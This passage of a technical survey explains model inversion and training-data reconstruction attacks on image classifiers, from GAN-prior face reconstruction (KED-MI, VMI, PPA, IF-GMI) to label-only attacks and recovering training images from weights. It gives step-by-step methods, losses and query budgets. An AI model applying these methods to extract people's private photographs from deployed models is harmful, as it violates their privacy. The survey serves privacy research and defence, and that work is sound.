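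*MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) independently compared many attacks under identical conditions, with FFHQ as the public data and a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub as the target. GMI scored 15% and KED-MI 40%, while the best later attacks scored above 80%. KED-MI therefore also beat GMI outside the original paper, but 40% is a fairer guide than 81% to how well it works with ordinary public data.

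### Attacking several models at once

A company may train several models on the same private data, such as a small one for phones and a large one for its servers. Chen and colleagues extended KED-MI to attack such models together. The discriminator learns soft labels from all of them, and the identity loss is the average of their identity losses. The attack's accuracy was 72% to 81% with one face recogniser, 90% to 92% with two, and 95% with all three. GMI also improved, to 67% with three models.

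Each model has accidental quirks that the search can exploit, and using several models makes this harder. An image that VGG16 matches to the target because of a quirk is unlikely to be matched by ResNet-152, whereas both should match a real likeness. A company that releases a second model trained on the same photographs may therefore make the first one easier to attack.

Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, measured how common such accidents are. They made 1,500 reconstructions with KED-MI and tested them on a second model trained on the same people. About 27% fitted the target model well but the second model badly.

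Their remedy gives part of the same benefit to an attacker who has only one model. The attacker trains three substitute models to imitate the target model's outputs on public photographs, then searches for faces that satisfy all four models. The substitutes aren't trained on the private data, so they can't add any information about it that the target model doesn't already contain. But each model has different quirks, so a face is less likely to satisfy all four by accident.

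Nguyen and colleagues also changed the identity loss. The usual loss compares Anna's score with everyone else's, so the search can succeed by making an image look less like Ben instead of more like Anna. Their loss directly rewards a high raw score for Anna. Together, the two changes raised attack accuracy on the standard face test above 90% for the first time.

### The variational attack

Wang and colleagues took a more formal route to the same goal, in an attack called variational model inversion, or VMI. They started by defining what a perfect attack would produce, which is a distribution q that matches the distribution of private images of a person y. They measured the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. By Bayes' rule, minimising it is the same as minimising

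average of −log p(y | x) over images x from q + KL divergence of q from the distribution of all private images

The target model provides an estimate of the first term. The attacker can't compute the second, because it requires the private images, so VMI uses the public generator in their place. The objective becomes

average of −log p(y | G(z)) over latent vectors z from q + γ × KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

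where p(z) is the normal distribution that the generator normally draws from. This replacement relies on an assumption that the private images are among those a publicly trained generator can produce, even if it would produce them with different frequencies.

The number γ controls how much the attacker trusts the prior. When γ is zero, only the target model's confidence matters, and the best answer is a single image. When γ is one, Bayes' rule gives the best answer for this generator and target model. When γ is very large, the target model has almost no effect, and the attack produces random faces. In general, the best q(z) is proportional to p(z) × p(y | G(z))^(1/γ).

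KED-MI has no such term to keep the distribution spread out. The average loss over many points can't be lower than the loss at the best one, so the search can always reduce the loss by shrinking σ towards zero around that point. Wang and colleagues point out that in theory KED-MI's distribution therefore collapses to a single latent vector. VMI's KL term prevents this because it grows without limit as σ approaches zero. For one normally distributed entry of the latent vector, the term equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

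VMI also differs in two practical ways. It can use normalizing flows, networks that represent much more complicated distributions than a Gaussian. It also works with StyleGAN, a stronger generator that lets the attacker give each layer its own latent vector. The early layers mostly affect the shape of the face and the later ones lighting and shading, so the attack can concentrate on the layers that determine identity. However, VMI does not use the target model's soft labels to train its generator.

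On 1,000 people from CelebA, VMI reached 37% with an older type of generator and up to 58% with StyleGAN, while GMI reached 7%. Much of the gain therefore came from a better generator. These scores can't be compared directly with KED-MI's 72% or 81%, because the target model, the split of the photographs and the evaluation classifier all differed. GMI has scored from 4% to 46% on 1,000 people from CelebA, depending on who ran it and against which model. The 7% comes from a version of GMI written for the VMI paper, because no public code was available.

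The experiments also show that attack accuracy falls as the reconstructions become more varied. With StyleGAN and a normal distribution, raising γ from 0 to 0.1 lowered attack accuracy from 57% to 23% but nearly doubled recall, from 0.22 to 0.42. Recall here is the share of a person's real photographs that fall within the range of the reconstructions, as measured by a general-purpose image network.

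### How far the recovered distribution matches the real one

A successful attack of this kind shows that the generator can produce a range of faces that the target model, and often a second classifier, classifies as Anna. Those faces may not vary in the same way as Anna's photographs, however.

The formula for VMI's best distribution shows why. It multiplies how common a face is among public faces by how strongly the target model associates that face with Anna. Suppose that half of the public faces are smiling, and that the target model ignores smiles because they don't help to identify anyone. Then about half of the reconstructions will smile, whether Anna smiled in all her photographs or in none. A good face recogniser learns to ignore expression, pose and lighting, which are the things that differ most between photographs of one person. *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022) points out that classifiers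 in general only need features that separate a class from the others, and might not learn the class's remaining characteristics.

Measurements suggest that the match is poor. In the *MIBench* comparison, Qiu and colleagues found a recall of only 0.055 for KED-MI, so its reconstructions missed nearly all of the variation in the real photographs. In the VMI experiments, a variant with a similar generator, a normal distribution and no KL term had a recall of 0.03. Both figures fit the prediction that a distribution will shrink if nothing keeps it wide, although KED-MI's published examples clearly vary. GMI scored 0.80 in the *MIBench* test, but only 2.5% of its images fell within the range of the real photographs, so its high recall probably reflects widely scattered failures. All these measurements are rough because they use five reconstructions per person.

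Attack accuracy can be high even when the images look nothing like the private data. When Jang and colleagues ran VMI on digits with Korean characters as public data, the evaluation classifier accepted 94% of the results, yet essentially none fell within the range of real digits. On chest X-rays, VMI's reconstructions reached 69% attack accuracy, while the evaluation classifier correctly classified only 50% of unseen real X-rays. The attack seems to have exaggerated the features that classifiers use, producing images that are easier to classify than those of real patients.

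How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. One good likeness may be enough to identify Anna, even if every other detail of the picture is invented. Wang and colleagues describe attackers who need more, either to deceive a security system that checks a series of images or to steal the contents of a proprietary dataset. Stealing the dataset requires recovering the variation in the private data, but most of the variation in these reconstructions comes from photographs the attacker already had.

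## High-resolution faces from a ready-made image generator

An attacker who uses KED-MI, the earlier standard, has to train a new generator for every target model and gets faces of only 64 × 64 pixels. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues removed both limits in *Plug & Play Attacks*. Their attack, usually called PPA, uses a face generator that anyone can download and reconstructs faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The attacker needs white-box access to the target model but doesn't have to train anything.

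### How the attack searches

The generator is StyleGAN2, which its developers trained on the FFHQ faces. Its mapping network turns the usual random latent vector z into a second vector w of 512 numbers, and its synthesis network turns w into an image. PPA searches over w because different features are more separate in w than in z, so the search can change the hair with less risk of also changing the nose.

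GMI and KED-MI penalise any image that the discriminator rates as unrealistic. Struppek and colleagues left this penalty out because it pulls the results towards the public photographs and away from the private ones. When they put it back, attack accuracy against one face recogniser fell from 94% to 79%.

To reconstruct Anna's face, the attacker first generates 2,000 random faces and runs each one, along with its mirror image, through the target model. The attacker keeps the 200 faces with the highest average score for Anna and refines each through 50 steps of gradient descent. At every step, the attacker crops the face, shrinks it to the target model's input size and cuts out a random patch covering at least 90% of it before computing the loss. This favours faces that still score well when the crop shifts slightly.

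By the end, nearly all 200 results score close to 1 for Anna, whether or not they look like her. The attacker therefore cuts 100 random patches out of each image, some as small as half of it, averages the target model's scores for them, and keeps the 50 images with the highest averages. In one example, three very different faces all scored close to 1 for the same person but averaged close to zero over such patches.

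This last selection matters more than the first. Removing it lowered attack accuracy from 94% to 80%, whereas replacing the first selection with random starting points lowered it only to 90%. A real attacker could select images the same way, because the procedure uses only the target model.

### Why the usual loss stalls

Earlier attacks used cross-entropy as the identity loss, which is the negative logarithm of the target model's confidence for Anna. The model computes its confidence scores from raw scores called logits, one for each person. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to Anna's logit is simply

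confidence for Anna − 1

The gradient is −0.5 at a confidence of 0.5, but only −0.01 at 0.99. The search therefore almost stops once the confidence is high, even if the face looks nothing like Anna. Most visible changes happen early, and the final face may keep many features of the random face the search started from.

PPA instead uses the Poincaré distance, which comes from hyperbolic geometry. Let u be the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and let v be the ideal answer, with 0.9999 for Anna and 0 for everyone else. The loss is

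arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

where arcosh is the inverse hyperbolic cosine. As u approaches the ideal answer, the term 1 − ‖u‖² shrinks, so small remaining differences still count.

For example, suppose the other people's logits are small and evenly spread. Raising Anna's entry in u from 0.9 to 0.99 then lowers the Poincaré loss by about 2.3, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss by about 2.3 again. When the confidence for Anna rises by the same amounts, the cross-entropy falls by only about 0.1 and 0.01. Part of the benefit probably comes just from using logits, which can keep rising after the confidence has levelled off near 1. PPA's accuracy fell from 94% to 76% when cross-entropy replaced the Poincaré loss.

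### Accuracy and cost

The researchers compared PPA with earlier attacks on a ResNet-18 that recognises the 530 actors in FaceScrub, using FFHQ as the public data. PPA scored 88%, VMI 62%, GMI 13% and KED-MI 6%. PPA and VMI used the same generator, so PPA's lead over VMI comes from the search. The comparison with GMI and KED-MI is less fair because their generators were designed for small images and had to be enlarged.

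With the downloaded generator, PPA reached 90% to 95% accuracy on 13 recognisers trained on FaceScrub, and 73% to 83% on three trained on 1,000 people from CelebA. With a generator trained on MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces taken from works of art, it still reached 73% to 80% on FaceScrub but only 31% to 40% on CelebA. Struppek and colleagues suspect that the art collection lacks variety, and it contains few faces with darker skin.

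The generator must have added the fine skin texture, the clothes and the background, because the private photographs were much smaller than the reconstructions and mostly showed only the face. The reconstructions' higher resolution therefore does not mean that they reveal more detail about the person.

One of the paper's comparisons also makes the attack look more accurate than it is. The researchers measured the distance between faces with FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network. For the FaceScrub recognisers, reconstructions were typically about 0.72 from the closest photograph of the real person, while two real photographs of the same actor were 0.63 apart on average. The average distance from a reconstruction to all of the person's photographs would be greater than the distance to the closest one, so the gap is larger than these figures suggest.

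PPA's advantage in speed is clearer. On one graphics processor, PPA took about five minutes per person to produce 200 candidates. VMI took about 35 minutes per person in its simpler version and two hours in its more flexible one. At these rates, attacking all 530 actors would take about two days with PPA, 13 days with the simpler VMI and 44 days with the more flexible one. The attacker can also use the same generator against any other face recogniser.

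### Why searching inside a generator works

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains geometrically why these attacks succeed. The images that a generator can produce form a manifold, which is like a curved sheet inside the much larger space of all possible images. If a bead can slide along a sheet but can't leave it, and something pushes the bead at an angle, only the part of the push that runs along the sheet moves it.

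Here the push is g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Let J be the table that shows how fast each pixel changes with each entry of the latent vector. A gradient step of size η in the latent vector changes the image by approximately

−η J Jᵀ g

Multiplying by J Jᵀ removes every part of g that points away from the sheet. Even when the image is a realistic face, g looks mostly like static. A search over latent vectors filters out most of this static, which a search over pixels would follow.

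The researchers measured how much of the gradient is useful with an alignment score:

alignment = length of the part of g that lies along the sheet / length of g

A score of 1 means the whole gradient lies along the sheet. Two ordinary face recognisers scored only about 0.15 and 0.18 on a closely related measure, which uses the gradients of the model's outputs. A random direction would score slightly lower.

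Peng and colleagues predicted that a model would leak more if its gradients were better aligned. To test this, they retrained one face recogniser to raise its alignment and attacked several versions of it:

| Alignment | Recogniser's accuracy on new photographs | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (ordinary model) | 97% | 78% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.34 | 94% | 81% |
| 0.41 | 92% | 70% |

Attack accuracy rose by only three points, then fell sharply. Even the small rise supports the prediction, because the recogniser was becoming less accurate, which usually makes a model harder to attack. The later fall shows that alignment alone can't predict how much a model leaks.

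A stronger attack based on the same idea crops, flips or rotates the image in 50 slightly different ways at each step and averages the gradients, so that much of the static cancels out. This raised PPA's accuracy on one recogniser from 71% to 84% but took about three times as long. Averaging over copies with added random noise instead raised accuracy by less than two percentage points on the same recogniser. Cropping and rotating may therefore also help by ruling out faces that score well in only one position.

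### What later attacks changed

Other researchers have improved the loss, the generator or both. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces PLG-MI, an attack that changes both. The attacker runs all the public photographs through the target model, keeps those that score highest for each private person, and gives them that person's name as a pseudo-label. If Anna is a young woman with blond hair, most of the photographs labelled "Anna" will probably show similar women. The attacker then trains a generator that takes a name as well as a latent vector, so the search for Anna covers only faces of her type.

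PLG-MI's max-margin loss is the highest logit among the other people minus Anna's logit. Its gradient with respect to Anna's logit is always −1, so it can't vanish. On a VGG16 trained on CelebA, with FFHQ as the public data, PLG-MI scored 89% and KED-MI scored 34%. The paper also reports 100% on a ResNet-152 with FFHQ, but this is probably a copying error, because the PLG-MI and KED-MI figures are identical to those for public photographs from CelebA itself. PLG-MI requires the attacker to train a new generator for each target, which PPA avoids.

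Nguyen and colleagues' combination of a logit loss and three substitute models is known as LOMMA. It raised KED-MI's accuracy on face.evoLVe from 81% to 93%, and the new loss alone achieved nearly all of this gain. The loss includes a penalty that keeps the model's internal features close to values typical of public photographs, because otherwise the search could raise Anna's logit simply by making all the features larger. With GMI, the substitute models helped more than the loss on face.evoLVe, but less on the other two recognisers. Substitute models also help PPA. In *MIBench*, Qiu and colleagues found that the Poincaré loss worked best without substitutes, but that the logit loss with substitutes reached 94.5%.

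*A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extends the search deeper into the generator. StyleGAN2 builds an image in a chain of blocks. The paper's attack, IF-GMI, first finds a good w as PPA does, then adjusts the numbers that pass from one block to the next, within a set limit. The search can now leave the original sheet for nearby images that no single w would produce.

This helps most when the generator is a poor match for the private data. With the art generator and a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA, PPA scored 40% and IF-GMI 78%. The limit on movement is meant to keep the images realistic, but removing it changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points in a test with the FFHQ generator.

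Another approach changes the generator itself. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks*, run an ordinary attack and treat its best reconstructions of a person as stand-ins for the private photographs. They adjust the generator slightly so that it produces similar faces more often, and then attack again. One round raised PPA's accuracy on a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA from 81% to 89%, and more rounds raised it further. For KED-MI with FFHQ, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, although the adjustment took 55 times as long as the attack.

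Qiu, Fang and colleagues tested most of these attacks on the same ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub:

| Attack | Accuracy with FFHQ | Accuracy with art portraits |
|---|---|---|
| GMI | 13% | 4% |
| KED-MI | 13% | 0.3% |
| GMI with LOMMA | 83% | 16% |
| KED-MI with LOMMA | 55% | 0.2% |
| PLG-MI | 76% | 44% |
| PPA | 96% | 63% |
| IF-GMI | 98% | 95% |

When the public data are ordinary photographs, IF-GMI scores only slightly higher than PPA. The other attacks again used enlarged versions of generators designed for small images, which partly explains their low scores. PLG-MI in particular does much better at the low resolution it was designed for.

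### Diffusion models as the prior

Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random static and remove the noise in many small steps. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) explains that they are awkward to use for model inversion because the network predicts the noise at each step, not the clean image, so its output is unsuitable for a loss that describes the image. The paper presents an attack on dataset distillation, in which an owner replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one. The attack adds a second network that predicts the clean image, and applies the extra constraints to that network.

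PIPE, an attack from *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025), targets a more sensitive kind of system: face logins that convert a face into a list of numbers and store only a protected form of that list, to stop a thief from recovering the face. With black-box access to the protection scheme, the attacker runs a collection of public faces through it and trains a diffusion model to turn the outputs back into faces. The attack counts as a success only if the login system accepts the rebuilt face as the original person, a more practical test than a score from an evaluation classifier.

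Neither result can be ranked against PPA, because PIPE reconstructs the face behind one stored record and the other attack targets a synthetic dataset. Attacks on ordinary classifiers still rely on StyleGAN2. In October 2026, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* used PPA and IF-GMI with a generator trained on FFHQ.

### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who sees only confidence scores has to estimate the gradient. At two queries per entry, estimating it for a latent vector of 512 numbers requires about 1,000 queries per step, or about 50,000 for the 50 steps PPA takes from one starting point.

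An attacker can also train a network on public photographs to turn a list of scores back into a face, then give it a perfect score for Anna and zero for everyone else. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested an attack of this type on a recogniser trained on CelebA, where it scored less than 2%. The paper's own attack used only the predicted names and scored 76%, so the first attack's low score was due to its method rather than a lack of information.

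Their attack relies on the idea that the most typical images of a person lie far from the boundary where the model switches to another name. It starts by generating random faces until the model names one of them Anna. The attacker then picks 32 random points on a small sphere around that face's latent vector z, turns each into an image and asks the model for a name. If some of the names are wrong, the attacker moves away from those points:

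new z = z − α × (sum of the directions that gave a wrong name) / 32

Here α sets the step size. If all 32 points get Anna's name, the attacker makes the sphere 30% larger and tries again. The search ends when the attacker can't find a larger sphere on which every sampled point gets her name.

The attack needed between 10,000 and 16,000 queries per person. At the 70 milliseconds per query that Fredrikson and colleagues measured in 2015, 16,000 queries would take about 19 minutes, less time than they needed for a single step over pixels. Limits on queries per minute would slow an attacker, and a service might ban an account that sends so many.

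Hiding the scores gave people limited protection. On CelebA, KED-MI reached 82% with full access to the weights, only six points more than the label-only attack. The gap was 12 points on FaceScrub, and on a third set of celebrity photographs the label-only attack did better by four points. However, all these images were only 64 × 64 pixels, and attacks that use the weights have since passed 90% on similar tests, so lacking the weights is probably a bigger disadvantage now than it was then.

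On CelebA, accuracy rose from 23% at the starting radius to 80% at a radius about six times larger, and then fell. Kahla and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear model, the estimated direction approaches the true gradient as the sphere grows. But in a deep network, the estimate gets worse when the sphere is large enough to reach regions where the boundary bends. The attacker has no real photographs of Anna with which to judge when to stop, but the stopping rule came close to the best result.

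*Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes another way to attack a model that returns only names. The attacker uses the model's error rate to estimate how far records typically lie from the decision boundary, and converts that distance into artificial confidence scores. The attacker then trains a network to reconstruct records from these scores, as one would with real scores.

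Some services also explain their predictions, for instance with a map of the pixels that most affected the result. Struppek and colleagues note that Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that such explanations improve reconstructions, and Wang and Luan list these maps among the signals that attackers can use. When the map is the gradient itself, a single query returns a value for every pixel, while estimating the same gradient from confidence scores takes about 20,000 queries for a photograph of 10,000 pixels. Many maps reveal less because they are blurred or show only the size of each pixel's effect, not its direction.

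## Recovering individual training images from the weights alone

Haim and colleagues devised an attack that recovers specific training images, unlike attacks that search inside an image generator. The attacker treats the trained weights as the result of a known calculation and solves for the images that went into it.

### What training leaves in the weights

The attack relies on a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about the weights that training leads to. In the two-class case, such as animals and vehicles, the network outputs a single number Φ(θ; x) for a picture x, where θ is the list of all its weights. This number is positive for one class and negative for the other, and the correct label y is +1 or −1.

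The theorem covers networks of ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. It requires that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. This excludes networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer, and networks that add constants, called biases, after the first layer. The theorem also assumes a standard loss for two classes, training in infinitesimally small steps, and a network that classifies every training example correctly at some point in training.

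After that point the loss keeps shrinking towards zero and the weights keep growing, but their proportions settle down. They approach a solution of the maximum-margin problem:

make ‖θ‖² as small as possible, subject to yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Strictly, they approach a point that meets the first-order conditions for a solution, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions, and it may not be the best solution. At such a point,

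θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the gradient of the output for example i with respect to the weights, and λᵢ is a multiplier that is never negative and is zero unless yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) is exactly 1. Examples that meet this condition lie on the margin, closest to the boundary between the classes. The final weights are therefore a sum of contributions from these training examples.

An engineer knows the examples and finds the weights. The attacker knows the weights, starts with random candidate pictures, and adjusts them and their multipliers to minimise

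‖θ − Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖² + penalty for negative multipliers + penalty for impossible pixel values

The only prior is the last term, which keeps brightness within the valid range. The attacker doesn't know how many training examples there were or how many belonged to each class, but an upper bound on the total is enough. The attacker can use twice that many candidates and give each label to half of them. Surplus candidates can take a multiplier of zero or duplicate others.

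### How many pictures came back

Haim and colleagues first tried the attack on 20 points on a circle, with alternating labels. It recovered all 20, with some noise, while an ordinary search for inputs with extreme scores recovered seven.

They then attacked two networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and trained on 500 pictures. One separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour pictures, and the other separated odd from even handwritten digits. Training ran for a million passes through the data, and the networks classified 78% and 88% of new pictures correctly, respectively. The researchers ran the attack 100 times with different settings, which produced 100,000 candidates for each network. Each run took about half an hour.

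To judge the results, they found the closest candidates for each training picture, averaged them, and compared the average with the picture using the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, count a reconstruction as good if its SSIM is at least 0.4, because they found such pairs look alike. By this standard, they recovered 40 of the 500 pictures from an animals-and-vehicles network of the same design.

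A real attacker couldn't use the training pictures to choose the best candidates. Among 100,000 candidates, a few might also resemble a training picture by chance, but chance would not explain why the good matches were for pictures on or near the margin, as the theorem predicts. Pictures far from the margin were compared with just as many candidates, and none had a good match.

### Two training sets with the same weights

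The attack is reliable only if the equation has a single solution, and in simple cases it has many. For example, a classifier without a bias might take a point (x₁, x₂) and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If its training set contains a positive example at (2, 0) and a negative one at (−2, 0), both constraints reduce to 2w₁ ≥ 1, so the maximum-margin weights are (0.5, 0).

Now suppose that the examples are (2, 1) and (−2, 1) instead. The constraints become 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. Adding them gives w₁ ≥ 0.5, so the smallest weights that satisfy both are again (0.5, 0). For this classifier, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is simply the example, and the equation reads

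(0.5, 0) = ⅛ × (2, 1) − ⅛ × (−2, 1)

The first training set satisfies the equation with the same multipliers, and so would (2, 1000) and (−2, 1000). An attacker who has only the weights can't tell which of these sets the owner used. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding a second layer doesn't remove this ambiguity if the network remains linear. The equation still determines only the weighted sum Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, which infinitely many training sets share.

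ReLU units make a difference because each one switches on for some examples and not for others. In a network with one hidden layer, the weights leading into unit j satisfy

wⱼ = vⱼ × (sum of λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ over the examples that switch unit j on)

where vⱼ is the weight leading out of the unit. If only one margin example switches it on, the unit's weights are a scaled copy of that example. If several do, the weights are a blend, but other units contain different blends of the same examples, and the attacker can use the differences to separate them. More units therefore give the attacker more equations to work with.

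Each weight gives one equation. Haim and colleagues' network for colour pictures has about 4.1 million weights. Its 500 training pictures contain 3,072 numbers each, so there are about 1.5 million unknowns, including the multipliers. Shen and colleagues point out that recovery is generally impossible with fewer equations than unknowns. Having more equations doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the equations are nonlinear and many may repeat the same information.

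Shen and colleagues prove that weights can uniquely determine training examples in one family of two-layer networks, whose units raise their input to the third or a higher power. The proof requires the margin examples to have length 1 and be linearly independent. It also requires a very wide network, with at least 4.7 million hidden units if the units cube their input and each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The result doesn't explain why the attack succeeds on ReLU networks with 1,000 units per layer.

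### False training sets

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) shows how to construct false training sets that satisfy the equation just as well as the real one does. If two examples have the same label and switch on the same units, a suitable average can replace them and the equation still holds. An example can also be split into two, one on each side of it, provided that both keep its label and switch on the same units.

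Real data often don't vary in some directions. In pictures of handwritten digits, for instance, the corners are nearly always black. Refael and colleagues prove that, for two-layer networks trained on such data, false examples can be arbitrarily far from every real example.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. The distant examples differ from the real ones in directions where the training data have no component and the trained weights are therefore zero. An attacker could in principle recover the real example by removing a candidate's components in those directions. Knowing the valid range of pixel values also rules out many false sets. Averages of several pictures are a more serious obstacle, because the equation can't be used to distinguish them from real pictures.

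Such averages did appear in an experiment on CIFAR-10. Researchers shifted every pixel value in the training set by a constant, then attacked the trained network without a penalty on pixel values. After a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions vaguely resembled a few training pictures, and after a shift of 5 they resembled none. Many looked like blends of several pictures.

On artificial data, attacks that started from different distances all ended with nearly the same loss, but some of their reconstructions were much further from the training data than others. An attacker therefore can't use the loss to judge which reconstructions are accurate. Shen and colleagues observed something similar in Haim and colleagues' attack, where the reconstructions first improved and then drifted away from the training images while the loss was still falling.

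Refael and colleagues suggest shifting the training data by a secret amount as a defence, but acknowledge that an attacker might infer the shift from the weights. The shift would also be hard to keep secret from someone with a working copy of the model, because they need to shift their inputs by the same amount to use it.

### More classes, other losses and pretrained networks

Buzaglo and colleagues extended the attack to networks with more than two classes by replacing the output Φ with the score for the correct class minus the highest other score. They recovered 101 of 500 pictures in ten classes, compared with 40 of 500 in two classes. They suggest that this is because more pictures lie close to a boundary when there are more classes. The ten-class network classified only 32% of new pictures correctly.

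They also found a way to do without the maximum-margin theorem. Many engineers train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When training settles at a point where the gradient of the total loss is zero, the weights satisfy

θ = −(1 / strength of the weight decay) × Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

where ℓ′ᵢ is how fast the loss on example i rises with the network's output. This has the same form as the earlier equation, but it holds for other losses too, such as squared error. Examples with a high loss make a larger contribution and were easier to recover.

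Weight decay also let the attack work on a wider range of networks. Haim and colleagues got their best results when the first layer started with unusually small weights, and they could not make the attack work on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture. Buzaglo and colleagues trained networks with weight decay and recovered pictures from some with ordinary starting weights and from one with a single convolutional layer.

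The number of training pictures still mattered a lot. With two classes and 10 pictures, the researchers recovered the whole training set from even fairly narrow networks. With 500 pictures, they recovered no more than 8% from any network. In the largest test, on 5,000 pictures, they used a network with 10,000 units per layer, or about 131 million weights, and recovered some pictures at lower quality.

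Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked a more practical kind of model in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. An owner with few pictures often starts from a large public network, which turns each picture into a short list of numbers called an embedding, and trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. In this study, each embedding had 768 numbers and the classifier had 500 hidden units. The classifier was trained on 100 photographs, either of food or of plants and animals, and in most cases classified more than 95% of new photographs correctly.

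The attacker first solves the equation for the embeddings instead of the pixels, which greatly reduces the number of unknowns. One hundred colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels contain about 15 million numbers, but their embeddings contain only 76,800, and the small classifier has about 385,000 weights. For each embedding, the attacker then searches for a picture that the public network would turn into it.

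Many of the results clearly show the same subject as a training photograph and look similar to it. They are less exact than the small pictures that Haim and colleagues recovered, partly because an embedding leaves out some detail. The researchers did not recover the original photograph exactly even when they started from its true embedding.

Oz and colleagues also found a way to select good candidates without seeing the training set. Converting one embedding into a picture takes about half an hour, so converting all 25,000 candidates would take more than a year on one processor. Good candidates from different runs tend to resemble one another, so the researchers sorted the candidates into 1,000 clusters, averaged the candidates in each of the 45 largest, and converted only those averages. Many of the resulting pictures matched training photographs. The method takes about a day and answers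 the main practical objection to the earlier experiments.

### How the optimiser affects the leak

The maximum-margin equation describes training by plain gradient descent. Many engineers use other optimisers (an optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, a very common optimiser, and Muon, a newer one. The margin problem for each optimiser uses a different measure of the size of the weights, so the attacker needs a different equation for each.

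With Adam, the idealised equation requires only that the weighted gradients sum to zero for every weight except those with the largest absolute value, where the signs must match. It specifies little about the sizes of the other weights and leaves far more unknowns than useful equations. The table gives the average SSIM of the 30 best reconstructions, made without a penalty on the pixels, from networks trained on 500 pictures.

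| Training pictures | SGD | Muon | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two classes | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Muon's lead is partly due to how quickly it trains. When Habani and colleagues trained models with all three optimizers to a very low loss on only 100 pictures, SGD scored 0.62 and Muon 0.70, while Adam stayed at 0.15. Adam's resistance to this type of attack may not extend to others.

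The success with Muon shows that the attack can work without a penalty on pixel values. This doesn't quite contradict *No Prior, No Leakage*, an earlier paper that two of these researchers also worked on, because that paper also treats the choice of starting candidates as prior knowledge.

The SGD figure of 0.23 is surprisingly low. It comes from Haim and colleagues' own network, and Buzaglo and colleagues counted 40 reconstructions above 0.4 from a similar one. The matching method probably explains much of the gap. Habani and colleagues paired each candidate with only one training picture, whereas the earlier teams chose from the results of many runs and averaged the closest. Counts of recovered pictures therefore depend on the scoring as well as the network.

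### An attacker who knows every record but one

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* assumes the attacker has much more information. The attacker has the trained model and every training record except one, and tries to recover the missing record.

For logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability p, this takes only arithmetic. If training reaches the minimum of the loss and the model has a bias, then

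Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) × (xᵢ, 1) = 0

where yᵢ is now 0 or 1. The attacker adds up the terms for the known records, and the missing record's term must cancel the total. Suppose that the missing term is (0.6, −0.2, 0.2). Its last entry is p − y, so dividing the first two entries by 0.2 gives the record, (3, −1). The last entry is positive, so the label must be 0.

Neural networks don't allow such a direct calculation, so the attacker trains a second network that takes the target model's weights as input and outputs the missing record. To get training data for this second network, the attacker can train many models, each on the known records plus a different substitute record.

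Hardly any real attacker knows this much, but the test is useful to a model's owner because a defence that stops this attacker should also stop one who knows less. The paper finds that differential privacy can stop this attacker at settings that reduce accuracy only slightly. The loss was far greater in the warfarin study, because hiding a pattern that runs through the whole population takes much more noise than hiding one record.

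### Training examples or lookalikes?

In *TLDR* (Training-Like Data Reconstruction), Suhail, Gupta and Sethi (2026) report reconstructions from classifiers of several designs, trained on much larger and more complex datasets than Haim and colleagues used. Their method uses no public data or pretrained models.

*Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (Suhail and Sethi, 2024) describes an earlier version, which trains a generator from scratch against the fixed classifier. Training rewards the generator for pictures that the classifier labels confidently, even after a small change to the pixels, and for pictures where the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is small. It also favours smooth, varied pictures with valid pixel values. Suhail and Sethi tested the method on four standard datasets, with up to 60,000 training pictures, and the reconstructions got worse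 as the training sets grew.

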